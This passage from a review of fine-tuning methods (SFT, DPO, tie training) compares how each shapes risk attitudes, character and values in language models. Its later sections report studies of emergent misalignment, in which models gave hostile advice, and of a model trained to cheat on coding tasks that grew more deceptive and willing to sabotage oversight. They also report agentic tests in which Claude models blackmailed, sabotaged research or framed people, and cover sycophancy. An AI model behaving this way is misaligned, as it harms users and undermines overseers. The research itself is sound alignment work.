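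The second test was a questionnaire about risks in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained to seek risk became the most willing to take financial risks and rated risky situations as the least threatening. Attitudes in the other areas changed much less. The questions have no exactly correct answers, because a utility function for money does not determine whether someone should take up a dangerous sport. Scores on the third test, a 13-item questionnaire used in financial planning, also moved in line with the training.

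### Imitation ahead at astronomical stakes

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods under a large shift, training Qwen3-8B on prizes of up to \$100 and then offering it prizes so large that the prompt had to explain what such sums could buy. Its rate of safe choices rose from about 2% to 70% with SFT, 52% with DPO, about 70% with a variant called tie training, and 39% with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity without changing its parameters.

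The untrained model's low rate fits the results of *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which measured how much of a gamble's average payout models would give up to avoid the risk. For Qwen3 8B, the amount stayed between −4% and 4% at stakes from \$10 to \$10 million. Four stronger models became more cautious as the stakes rose, and two of them went from about 5% to about 15%. Even those models are far from the target, since a CARA chooser with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would give up nearly all of the average payout at \$10 million.

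Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to score written reasoning about gambles. It ranked properly risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. This shows that a model can learn to distinguish the right degree of caution from too little or too much. It does not mean that a model can choose correctly that often, because recognizing the better of two finished arguments is easier than writing one.

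The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Gemma-3-12B-IT and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues report that training on gambles with money carried over partially to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money, with no significant loss of general knowledge. But a model that still rejects the safe option 30% of the time can't serve as a failsafe, and they describe making that choice reliable as an open problem.

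### Tie training

Tie training began as an addition to DPO. The LessWrong post *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* starts from a theorem that DPO leaves some weight on surface features that accompany good answers, even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that a model scores answers by summing weighted features and that training changes the weights only slightly.

The remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers and label each pair at random, or once in each direction. A single tied pair would teach an arbitrary preference, but opposite labels cancel it. If $m$ now stands for the DPO margin between the two answers, including the factor $\beta$, the loss for both labels together is

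$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest when $m$ is zero. If $m$ is 1, the label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, while the opposite label pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. Both answers have the same deep features, so training can bring the margin to zero only by reducing the weight on the surface features that differ.

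The post tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. In the training pairs, irrelevant details such as the street number almost always pointed to the better hotel. The tests kept that pattern, removed it or reversed it.

| Training pairs | Pattern kept | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
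| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models saw more data, but the models in the last two rows saw equal amounts, so the kind of tie mattered too. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this by choosing ties according to how much they would reduce reliance on surface features.

A tied pair of gambles could be a sure \$38 and a coin toss for \$100, which the CARA chooser values almost equally. The rules "take the sure thing" and "take the higher average" each rank one option above the other, so the tie is evidence against both rules.

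The version in the risk study, however, uses no rejected answers. Dhoot and colleagues, who reran the recipes, describe it as SFT in which 300 of the 1,000 questions have two or three options tied for best. Both methods that reached 70% were therefore forms of imitation. Nobody seems to have tried DPO with tied gambles, which would show whether ties could fix DPO's weaker result.

### A change of stakes and a change of task

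CARA makes the right answer simpler as prizes grow, so astronomical stakes are an easier test than they may seem. In one of the medium-stakes questions that Dhoot and colleagues reprint, the first option has a 14% chance of losing \$70,000 and otherwise pays \$28,000. The second has a 22% chance of the same loss and otherwise pays \$890,000. The second has a far higher average payoff, but a CARA chooser values the two gains almost equally, so the first option is right because its chance of loss is lower.

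A model could answer such questions with the rule "choose the option least likely to go wrong". Another set of questions, designed to detect too much caution, can expose that shortcut. In one question, the first option pays \$749 with a probability of 82% and otherwise nothing. The second has a 14% chance of paying nothing, a 6% chance of paying \$10.50, and an 80% chance of paying more than \$1,800. A model using the shortcut would choose the second option, because it is less likely to pay nothing. The CARA chooser prefers the first, because the second has a 20% chance of paying nothing or hardly more than nothing, compared with 18% for the first.

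Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models with the original data and settings. The table shows how often each chose the safe option at astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% |

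DPO hardly changed three of the models but did much better than SFT on the fourth. Within each model, the methods ranked in the same order when the gambles concerned computing time, lives or a user's money. Tie training helped one model greatly but did worse than plain SFT on two others. Each result comes from a single training run, and many of SFT's answers on Qwen3.5-9B were unreadable, so the exact figures are uncertain.

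Even within one model, the ranking of SFT and DPO changed with the task. When words such as "likely" replaced the numerical probabilities, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 90.6% of the time after SFT and 20.3% after DPO. When it had to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option, it scored 73.4% after DPO and zero after SFT. After SFT, it usually put the whole budget into the gamble without calculating anything.

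DPO may have succeeded on the budget task only because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the CARA chooser's share than to the share of an over-cautious or a risk-neutral chooser. The correct shares ranged from 8% to 69% and the risk-neutral share was always 100%, so a model that answered "50%" every time would score almost perfectly. DPO's median answer was 50%, in a reply only five tokens long.

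### What could reverse the ranking

The two original studies differ in nearly every part of their design. The details of the second study's recipes come from the rerun.

| Feature | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Six utility functions | One CARA function |
| Chosen answer | The label of an option | Reasoning about utility, then a label |
| Rejected answer | The other label | The reasoning of a risk-neutral chooser |
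| Mistakes to avoid | Too much and too little caution | Too little caution |
| Training data | The same choices for both methods | 1,000 answers for SFT, 600 pairs for DPO |
| Tuning | The same learning rate and two passes for both methods | Four passes for SFT, three for DPO |
| Shift when comparing the methods | None, only new lotteries | Much larger prizes |

Whether the answers are single letters or include written reasoning could matter most. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, which the second study used, DPO has little left to gain once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown ten-billion-fold, as in the pirate-speech example. When the answer is a single letter, the whole change falls on that letter. If each answer contains 200 tokens of reasoning and the change is spread evenly over both answers, each token's probability changes by only about 6%. Real training would concentrate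 the change where the answers differ, but DPO's loss could still get close to zero before the model writes much risk-averse reasoning, while SFT keeps training the model to write it.

The opposite rankings might also come from the size of the shift. DPO might fit the training range better while SFT generalizes further beyond it, and both studies would then be right about their own tests. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by training the same models on the same gambles, once with labels alone and once with written reasoning, and tuning each method separately. The table shows which method should do better under each explanation.

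| Answers and test | If the form of the answers decides | If the size of the shift decides |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ordinary stakes | DPO | DPO |
| Labels, astronomical stakes | DPO | SFT |
| Reasoning, ordinary stakes | SFT | DPO |
| Reasoning, astronomical stakes | SFT | SFT |

The original comparisons cover the first and last rows, where the two explanations agree. The rerun provides some evidence on the third row. The questions about too much caution are the closest to the training format, and the one question that Dhoot and colleagues reprint has prizes of at most a few thousand dollars. SFT beat DPO on these questions in all four models, by 14 to 41 points. This favours the explanation based on the form of the answers, but only weakly, because the DPO pairs never penalized too much caution and SFT had more data.

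Filling the second row would take little work, since it only requires offering larger prizes to models trained on labels. It would be best to include both CRRA and CARA targets. A model that has learned a CRRA rule should make the same choices when every prize grows a millionfold, while one that has learned a CARA rule should choose far more cautiously. A model that chooses more cautiously whenever the numbers are large would pass the CARA test but fail the CRRA one.

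## Comparisons on values and character, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can't calculate the right reply to someone who wants an opinion on a bad poem the way they can calculate the right choice between two gambles. Studies of values and character therefore rely on a classifier, another language model or a panel of experts to judge whether an answer shows the intended trait. Most of these studies also apply pairwise training and imitation one after the other, as developers do, so it is hard to tell what each contributes.

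### Training a character in stages

AI companies routinely train their assistants to have a particular character but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released a complete recipe in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three open models (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters) to adopt each of 11 characters. Some of these are mainly styles, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others involve values, including a loving character, one that puts humanity's flourishing first, and a malicious one that disguises harmful advice as helpful.

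The recipe has three steps.

1. The researchers write a constitution, which is a list of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected.
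3. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Imitation training on these texts completes the process.

In the second step, Maiya and colleagues added a penalty for drift and an imitation term with a weight of 0.1 to the DPO loss, so the training is not purely pairwise. Cho and colleagues' calculation, which they made for a larger weight, implies that this imitation term would raise the probability of the chosen answer at least as strongly as the DPO term does, if neither loss is averaged over the length of the answer.

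The pairs are also far from minimal, because the two answers differ in character and come from different models. DPO therefore also reinforces whatever else distinguishes the teacher's writing from the student's. The pairs would match more closely if one model wrote both answers, one with the constitution and one without.

The shared teacher may partly explain why the three models' trait preferences became more alike after training. Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. Another model then judged which trait the reply showed. Thousands of these choices produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training on the loving character and 0.87 after.

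Traits opposed to the trained character fell in the ratings, even though the constitutions describe only desired behavior. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. But the ratings are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose. The evidence is therefore which traits fell, such as arrogance after training on the loving character.

### How well each stage holds up

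To test how well the trained characters held up, Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts and added instructions telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models given the constitution only in their prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained with DPO alone.

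In a second test, the original model answered the user's first question in its usual manner, and the trained model answered the follow-up, "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines the share of each character's answers that it finds with how often it is right when it names that character.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
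| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then imitation | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A judge model also found the answers more coherent after both stages than after DPO alone, in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

The second stage added new data and further training, so these gains don't show that imitation instills character better than DPO does. Its data also resembled the test more closely, since a sixth of its texts were ten-turn conversations, while each DPO example contained one question and one answer. A model trained on longer conversations might stay in character for a second turn whatever the loss function. Giving DPO the same amount of extra training, on pairs of answers from longer conversations, would show whether the gains came from imitation or from the added data and training.

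A researcher posted a harder test of the same models in May 2026, using every character except the malicious one. Each model received a long prompt describing a task and some tools, then issued commands until it sent an email. The classifier used only the body of the email. Its average score was 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat answers but 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails.

The models with both stages of training still held up best. After the DPO stage alone, the score on emails was only 0.18 to 0.26, and the original models scored close to the 0.09 expected from guessing among 11 characters. In a follow-up, the researcher removed the tools and just asked for a draft of the email, which showed that most of the drop came from the agent setting and the rest from the switch to writing an email.

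The classifier had learned from chat answers, so it may have missed signs of character that a person would notice in an email. A sarcastic assistant may also have good reason to write a plain business email. That reason would not apply to honesty or caution, which should affect what an agent does as well as how it writes. This test measured only the writing, so it shows that a manner can fail to transfer to a new format but is weaker evidence about whether values transfer.

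### When imitation comes first

Most developers train models by imitation first, whereas Maiya and colleagues did so last. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through the more usual order. At intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Bhatia and colleagues treat the mix of these stances on a topic as the model's value on that topic.

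Imitation quickly changed the stances the models expressed. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. The models picked up the stances in the data, although neither dataset was meant to teach values. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

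Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets and concluded that this changed the models' values little or not at all. This conclusion fits DPO better than the other methods they tried. On the three topics in their main table, DPO changed the share of any stance by at most 13 points. But PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a pairwise method without a reference model, raised it by 27. Both increases are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

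DPO may have done so little because of the training data. In these datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the stance largely cancels in the DPO gradient. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had one model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO had almost no effect.

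When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its most common stance. This may be because the DPO loss can become small while the favored answer is still uncommon, as happened in the failed attempt to teach pirate speech.

DPO can therefore shift a value if the two answers in each pair differ in that value. The experiment does not show that DPO does this better than imitation, because it included no imitation run on the same chosen answers. It also tested the topics the pairs covered, so it measured near transfer.

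Bhatia and colleagues also report that values moved further when $\beta$ was larger, the opposite of what the theory of DPO predicts.

### What pairs add to good answers

An experiment on religious ethics comes closer to isolating what rejected answers add. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to reason within Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Seven scholars spent about a year finding questions that existing models answered badly and preparing about 2,800 good answers. The models' unacceptable answers then became the rejected answers in about 5,400 pairs. A scholar had written the chosen answer in 91% of those pairs, so the pairs mainly added information about what to avoid.

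Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, all with imitation and DPO on the same general data. One version also received the scholars' good answers during imitation, and another received both the good answers and the pairs. Three senior scholars then compared the versions on 150 new questions without knowing which version had produced which answer.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie or both failed |
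|---|---|---|---|
| General data against added good answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 34.2% |
| Added good answers against added answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 51.1% |

The good answers clearly helped, but the smaller benefit of the pairs could have been due to chance. The good answers made up only about 0.1% of the imitation examples, while the new pairs made up nearly 3% of the preference data, so the pairs had no obvious disadvantage in quantity. However, the pairs were used second, after the good answers had already brought much of the improvement. Training a version on the pairs without the good answers would show how much the pairs help on their own.

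Length may have inflated the first result. Answers averaged 152 words with general data alone and 340 with the good answers added, and the scholars tended to prefer longer answers. Length can't explain the second result, because those two versions gave answers of almost equal length. But the scholars' agreement with one another on that comparison was only slightly above chance.

Sencar and colleagues also checked whether the scholars favored the retrained models on questions they had written themselves. Each of the three scholars led a team that had helped prepare the training data and wrote 50 of the test questions.

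| Scholar | Retrained models preferred on own questions | Retrained models preferred on others' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Leader of team 2 | 45.0% | 61.9% |
| Leader of team 3 | 47.3% | 65.3% |

The differences run in opposite directions, so the judges showed no consistent favoritism. This comparison checks the judges but does not measure transfer, because the retrained models had learned from all three teams' data and most of the test questions were on topics covered in training.

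### Forty-nine values trained one at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used each method on one value at a time and measured the effect on many others. They started with the values in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and kept 66 that could be seen in a single conversation. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work, admitting uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary padding. Public preference datasets contained enough suitable pairs for 49 of the 66.

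The experiment used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from the Qwen family. Each was trained separately with DPO and SFT for each of the 49 values, producing 392 models.

| Feature | DPO runs | SFT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The base model after imitation of 19,748 examples unrelated to the values | The base model itself |
| Data for each value | 4,000 pairs from public datasets | 5,000 synthetic prompts with good answers |
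| Source of the answers | Existing preference data | One Qwen model, told to put the value above everything else |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

The tests put two values in conflict. In one scenario, a gardener facing the first frost wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune the roses, though online advice is contradictory. A confident answer favors directness, and a qualified one favors admitting uncertainty. Another model scores how well the reply follows each value, from 0 to 1. An initial quality check left 11,188 scenarios.

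Let $a$ be a model's average score on some value before training, and $a'$ its average afterwards. Liu and colleagues define the transfer score as

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A positive score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative score is the share of the original adherence that training removed. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for admitting uncertainty and is then trained on honest feedback. The first and third rows below show two possible outcomes, and the other rows show how the starting point affects the result.

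| Before | After | Calculation | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 / 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 / 0.10 | −0.50 |

The transfer score for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is twice the score for a rise from 0.60 to 0.70, though the rise is half as large. The DPO and SFT runs started from different models, so equal transfer scores may not reflect equal changes in behavior.

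Both methods worked on the value they targeted, with average transfer scores from 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of base model and method. Other values also changed, but less on average in every combination. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with DPO, the trained value scored 0.33 on average, and the average absolute change in other values was 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value produced a score of −0.79 on another.

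Changes in other values don't necessarily mean that training generalized well, because every scenario forces a choice between two values. A gain for one is largely a loss for the other, so no method could raise all 66 at once. An average over the other values can show how much training disturbed them, but not whether it made the model better overall.

The pattern of gains and losses depended more on the training method than on the base model. For each combination of the two, Liu and colleagues put the transfer scores in a matrix with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one. When each trained value's score on itself was left out, matrices from different base models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 if the method was the same. DPO and SFT matrices correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. An OLMo model trained with DPO therefore had side effects more like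 those of a Qwen model trained with DPO than those of an OLMo model trained with SFT.

The data, rather than the loss function, could account for the whole difference between DPO and SFT. All the DPO runs for a given value used the same pairs, and all the SFT runs used the same synthetic answers. A matched test would start both methods from the same model and train SFT on the chosen answers from the 4,000 pairs. Without that test, the study can't show which method transfers values better.

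### Why one value brings others with it

Training on a good value can have bad effects. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which models trained to be warmer made more errors and became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Arora and colleagues also found more sycophancy after training on a range of beneficial values. The effects of narrow training can also spread far beyond the trained behavior, as with harmful behavior in emergent misalignment and good behavior in reinforcement learning on positive traits.

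The log-linear model used earlier to explain DPO suggests how such side effects arise. Let $d_1$ be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair meant to teach one value, and let $d_2$ be the same difference for a pair that tests another value. A DPO step on the first pair moves the weights in the direction of $d_1$. The model's log-odds of preferring the better answer in the second pair then change by

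$$\Delta m_2 = \eta\, \beta\, w\, (d_1 \cdot d_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $w$ is the same factor as before. The second value gains if the two differences point in similar directions, and loses if they point in opposite ones.

Suppose the features are warmth, flattery and accuracy. In the pair that tests honesty, the better answer is accurate and doesn't flatter, while the worse one flatters and is inaccurate. Both are equally warm, so $d_2 = (0, -1, 1)$. The effect of teaching warmth depends on the training pair.

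| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | $d_1$ | Effect on honesty, $d_1 \cdot d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and flattering | Cool and plain | (1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Warm and plain | Cool and plain | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Warm and plain | Cool and flattering | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |

All the answers in this table are equally accurate, so accuracy does not affect the comparisons between them. If warm answers in ordinary data tend to flatter, as in the first row, training on them makes the model less honest. A minimal pair avoids this, and rejecting flattery makes the model more honest while it learns to be warm. If a model often flatters, imitating warm answers that never flatter, through SFT, will also make flattery less likely.

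Liu and colleagues measured something similar in real networks, which have no such list of features. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity over answers that follow it and over answers that violate it, and took the difference. The more similar these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to raise the other. The correlation was about 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Similarity between written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05, so developers can't judge from the wording of a constitution which values will support each other.

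The same measure helped predict how firmly a model would hold several values at once. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train 64 copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated one of those values into the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models whose six values were more alike internally were more likely to return to them, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was based on the values' written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could be chance.

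Side effects can work against the trained character. Maiya and colleagues' flourishing character is supposed to tell people hard truths, but the Qwen model trained on it scored 47.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, down from 54.7% before training. The loving character caused a similar drop. Neither character changed the Llama or Gemma models' scores by more than about three points. The Qwen model's score on a commonsense reasoning test rose by more than ten points with both characters, so the training may also have changed how it handled test questions in general.

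### Changes in character from ordinary training

Training unrelated to values can still change a model's character. In *Objective Matters*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned school mathematics by each of the paper's six methods and, at intervals, answered a questionnaire on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The changes were small at first. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, the model endorsed these traits more often under both SFT and DPO, with the largest increase under SFT. Odds ratio preference optimization and SFT with a penalty for drift caused no significant change.

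Neither rejected answers nor an anchor can explain this result alone. Of the two methods that use rejected answers, DPO changed the model's character, while odds ratio preference optimization kept it stable without an anchor. *Objective Matters* leaves the reference model out of its DPO formula, so it is unclear whether the DPO runs had their usual anchor.

The paper suggests that imitating the chosen answer and training against the rejected one together keep a model stable. That would fit the vision-language study in which a combined loss did better than SFT or DPO alone. But the contrastive part of the loss had a weight of only 0.05, so its large effect is surprising.

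A simpler possibility is that odds ratio preference optimization changed the model less in every respect. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with this method scored 60.0% on the mathematics test. The model trained with another of the six methods, a version of SFT in which some prompts explicitly request bad behavior, scored 73.5%, and that method's effect on character was close to that of plain SFT. Comparing the models at equal mathematics scores, instead of after equal training, would show whether the more stable methods protect a model's character or merely teach it more slowly.

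## Wide generalization without preference pairs, 2025 and 2026

Imitation training (SFT) on one narrow task can spread a disposition to new kinds of task without negative examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws, and the data included no rejected answers. The models then gave hostile and harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

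According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data framed as educational, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause it. The effect also seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant, which is careless or hostile if it puts a flaw in an ordinary program but helpful if it writes a flawed program for a lesson. The educational control suggests that a model's existing knowledge can make training sensitive to an author's reasons, even though the SFT loss has no term for them.

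### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Wrong answers in any field led to malicious replies on a test of 44 unrelated prompts, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

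Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or persona, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, and the rest of that persona's behavior comes with it. If $p$ is a persona and $D$ is a set of $n$ training answers, a Bayesian version of this idea is

$$P(p \mid D) \propto P(p)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, p)$$

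The table applies the formula to five flawed programs, with made-up probabilities. In the educational case, the user has asked for a flawed program.

| Persona | Belief before training | Chance of a flaw, ordinary request | Belief after five flaws | Chance of a flaw, educational request | Belief after five flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Careless | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
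| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

No rejected answer is necessary for this shift, because the personas already differ in how likely they are to write each answer.

The formula can't be the whole explanation, however. A fourth persona could always write flawed code but behave well otherwise. Even if its starting probability were one in 100,000, it would become more probable than the malicious persona after 28 examples, because it predicts the flaws better. A Bayesian learner with 6,000 examples would settle on that narrow persona. The explanation must also assume that gradient training strengthens an existing persona more easily than it builds a new one.

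Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, choosing from those that had become more active after training on wrong answers. They added each one to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the most influential feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story.

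Adding this feature to the original model produced malicious answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated such answers in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In models that had been behaving well, strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

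These experiments show that the features can cause the behavior. They are weaker evidence that the features explain all of its spread, because the researchers selected features for their power to cause the behavior. The same features also recur after training in different fields, which is more persuasive evidence.

The effects of narrow training don't always spread this far. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in a setting where it learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on wrong answers written by people had a broad effect only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had made it somewhat incoherent.

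Good behavior can spread in a similar way. According to OpenAI, SFT on 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment back to 0%. These examples restored a character the model had before, which is probably easier than teaching it a new one.

### Reasons in place of rejected answers

Anthropic has used imitation to make its Claude models behave better in situations unlike the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents that could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it by SFT on several kinds of data.

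| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar situations, safe action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, safe action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | | 19% |

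To get the ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues had the model write the training answers with an instruction to value honesty, respect rules and admit uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training on the answers.

The earlier gradient formula, in which SFT compares a good answer with the model's usual one, partly explains why training on safe actions alone did so little. If the model already acted safely in 78% of the training situations, the push toward safe action would be only $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$. Ethical reasoning was rarer at the start, so the push toward it would be larger. The formula also fits a result in the study's appendix, where placing an instruction to be ruthless before the good answers during training reduced misalignment further. We would expect this if the instruction made the model's usual answer worse.

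The advice data is the best evidence that imitation can produce far transfer. The model was trained only on chats in which it advised a user facing a dilemma, then tested in situations where it faced the dilemma itself and could act using tools. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. The final row of the table shows how much this step mattered.

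Training on situations close to the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like situations. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, while Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 also trained on situations like those in the test, so its perfect score shows only that its training generalized to similar situations.

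None of this data contains rejected answers, but some of it may still contain negative examples. Kutasov and colleagues describe their best methods as teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others. In a sample they published, a model trained on the advice data considers blackmail, gives reasons against it and chooses to comply with its shutdown. An answer that describes a bad action and rejects it contrasts good and bad behavior within a single text. Researchers could test whether that contrast matters by comparing training on such answers with training on answers that give the same reasons for the good action but never mention the bad one.

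### The same idea in small models

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a simple case with no such contrast. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems with boxed final answers. They then asked the model questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy, and counted how often it boxed its answer. In some versions, every training answer began with an extra sentence.

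| Extra sentence in the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the box itself | 97.4% |
| A remark that this is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |
| A promise of full effort on every question | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

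The examples alone fit two rules, "box answers in mathematics" and "box every answer". Rejecting unboxed answers to the same problems would not have shown which rule was intended, because both rules forbid such answers. The extra statement does show this, so a few words in a good answer can provide information that a rejected answer would not.

The model may simply learn to write the statement on any prompt and then act consistently with it. But the neutral sentences also increased boxing, for reasons the researchers could not explain, so the statement's content accounts for only part of the effect.

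Two further experiments looked at dispositions, one at concern for animals and the other at self-preservation. For the first, GPT-4.1 wrote 2,500 answers to everyday questions on topics such as food, pests and pets. It then rewrote the answers, keeping the recommendations but replacing concern for animals with practical reasons such as cost or cleanliness. Qwen3.5-4B showed more concern for animals on new prompts when its training answers had included the moral reasons. It still gave ordinary answers to coding questions, where animal welfare was irrelevant.

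This comparison nearly holds the recommended actions fixed while changing the trait they express. But the judge scored expressions of concern for animals, which the practical version of the training data omitted. The model may therefore have learned to repeat a kind of language more than to make different choices.

The models did well with a reason in every example and no comparison beforehand, whereas in the classroom studies explanation helped most after students had compared cases and could interfere with learning if it came first. A pretrained model may already represent the distinctions that students have to discover. It can also write out the reason again when given a new problem, which makes the rule easier to apply. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a model learns more from an explanation after training on contrasting pairs.

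### Imitation and the behavior of Gemini

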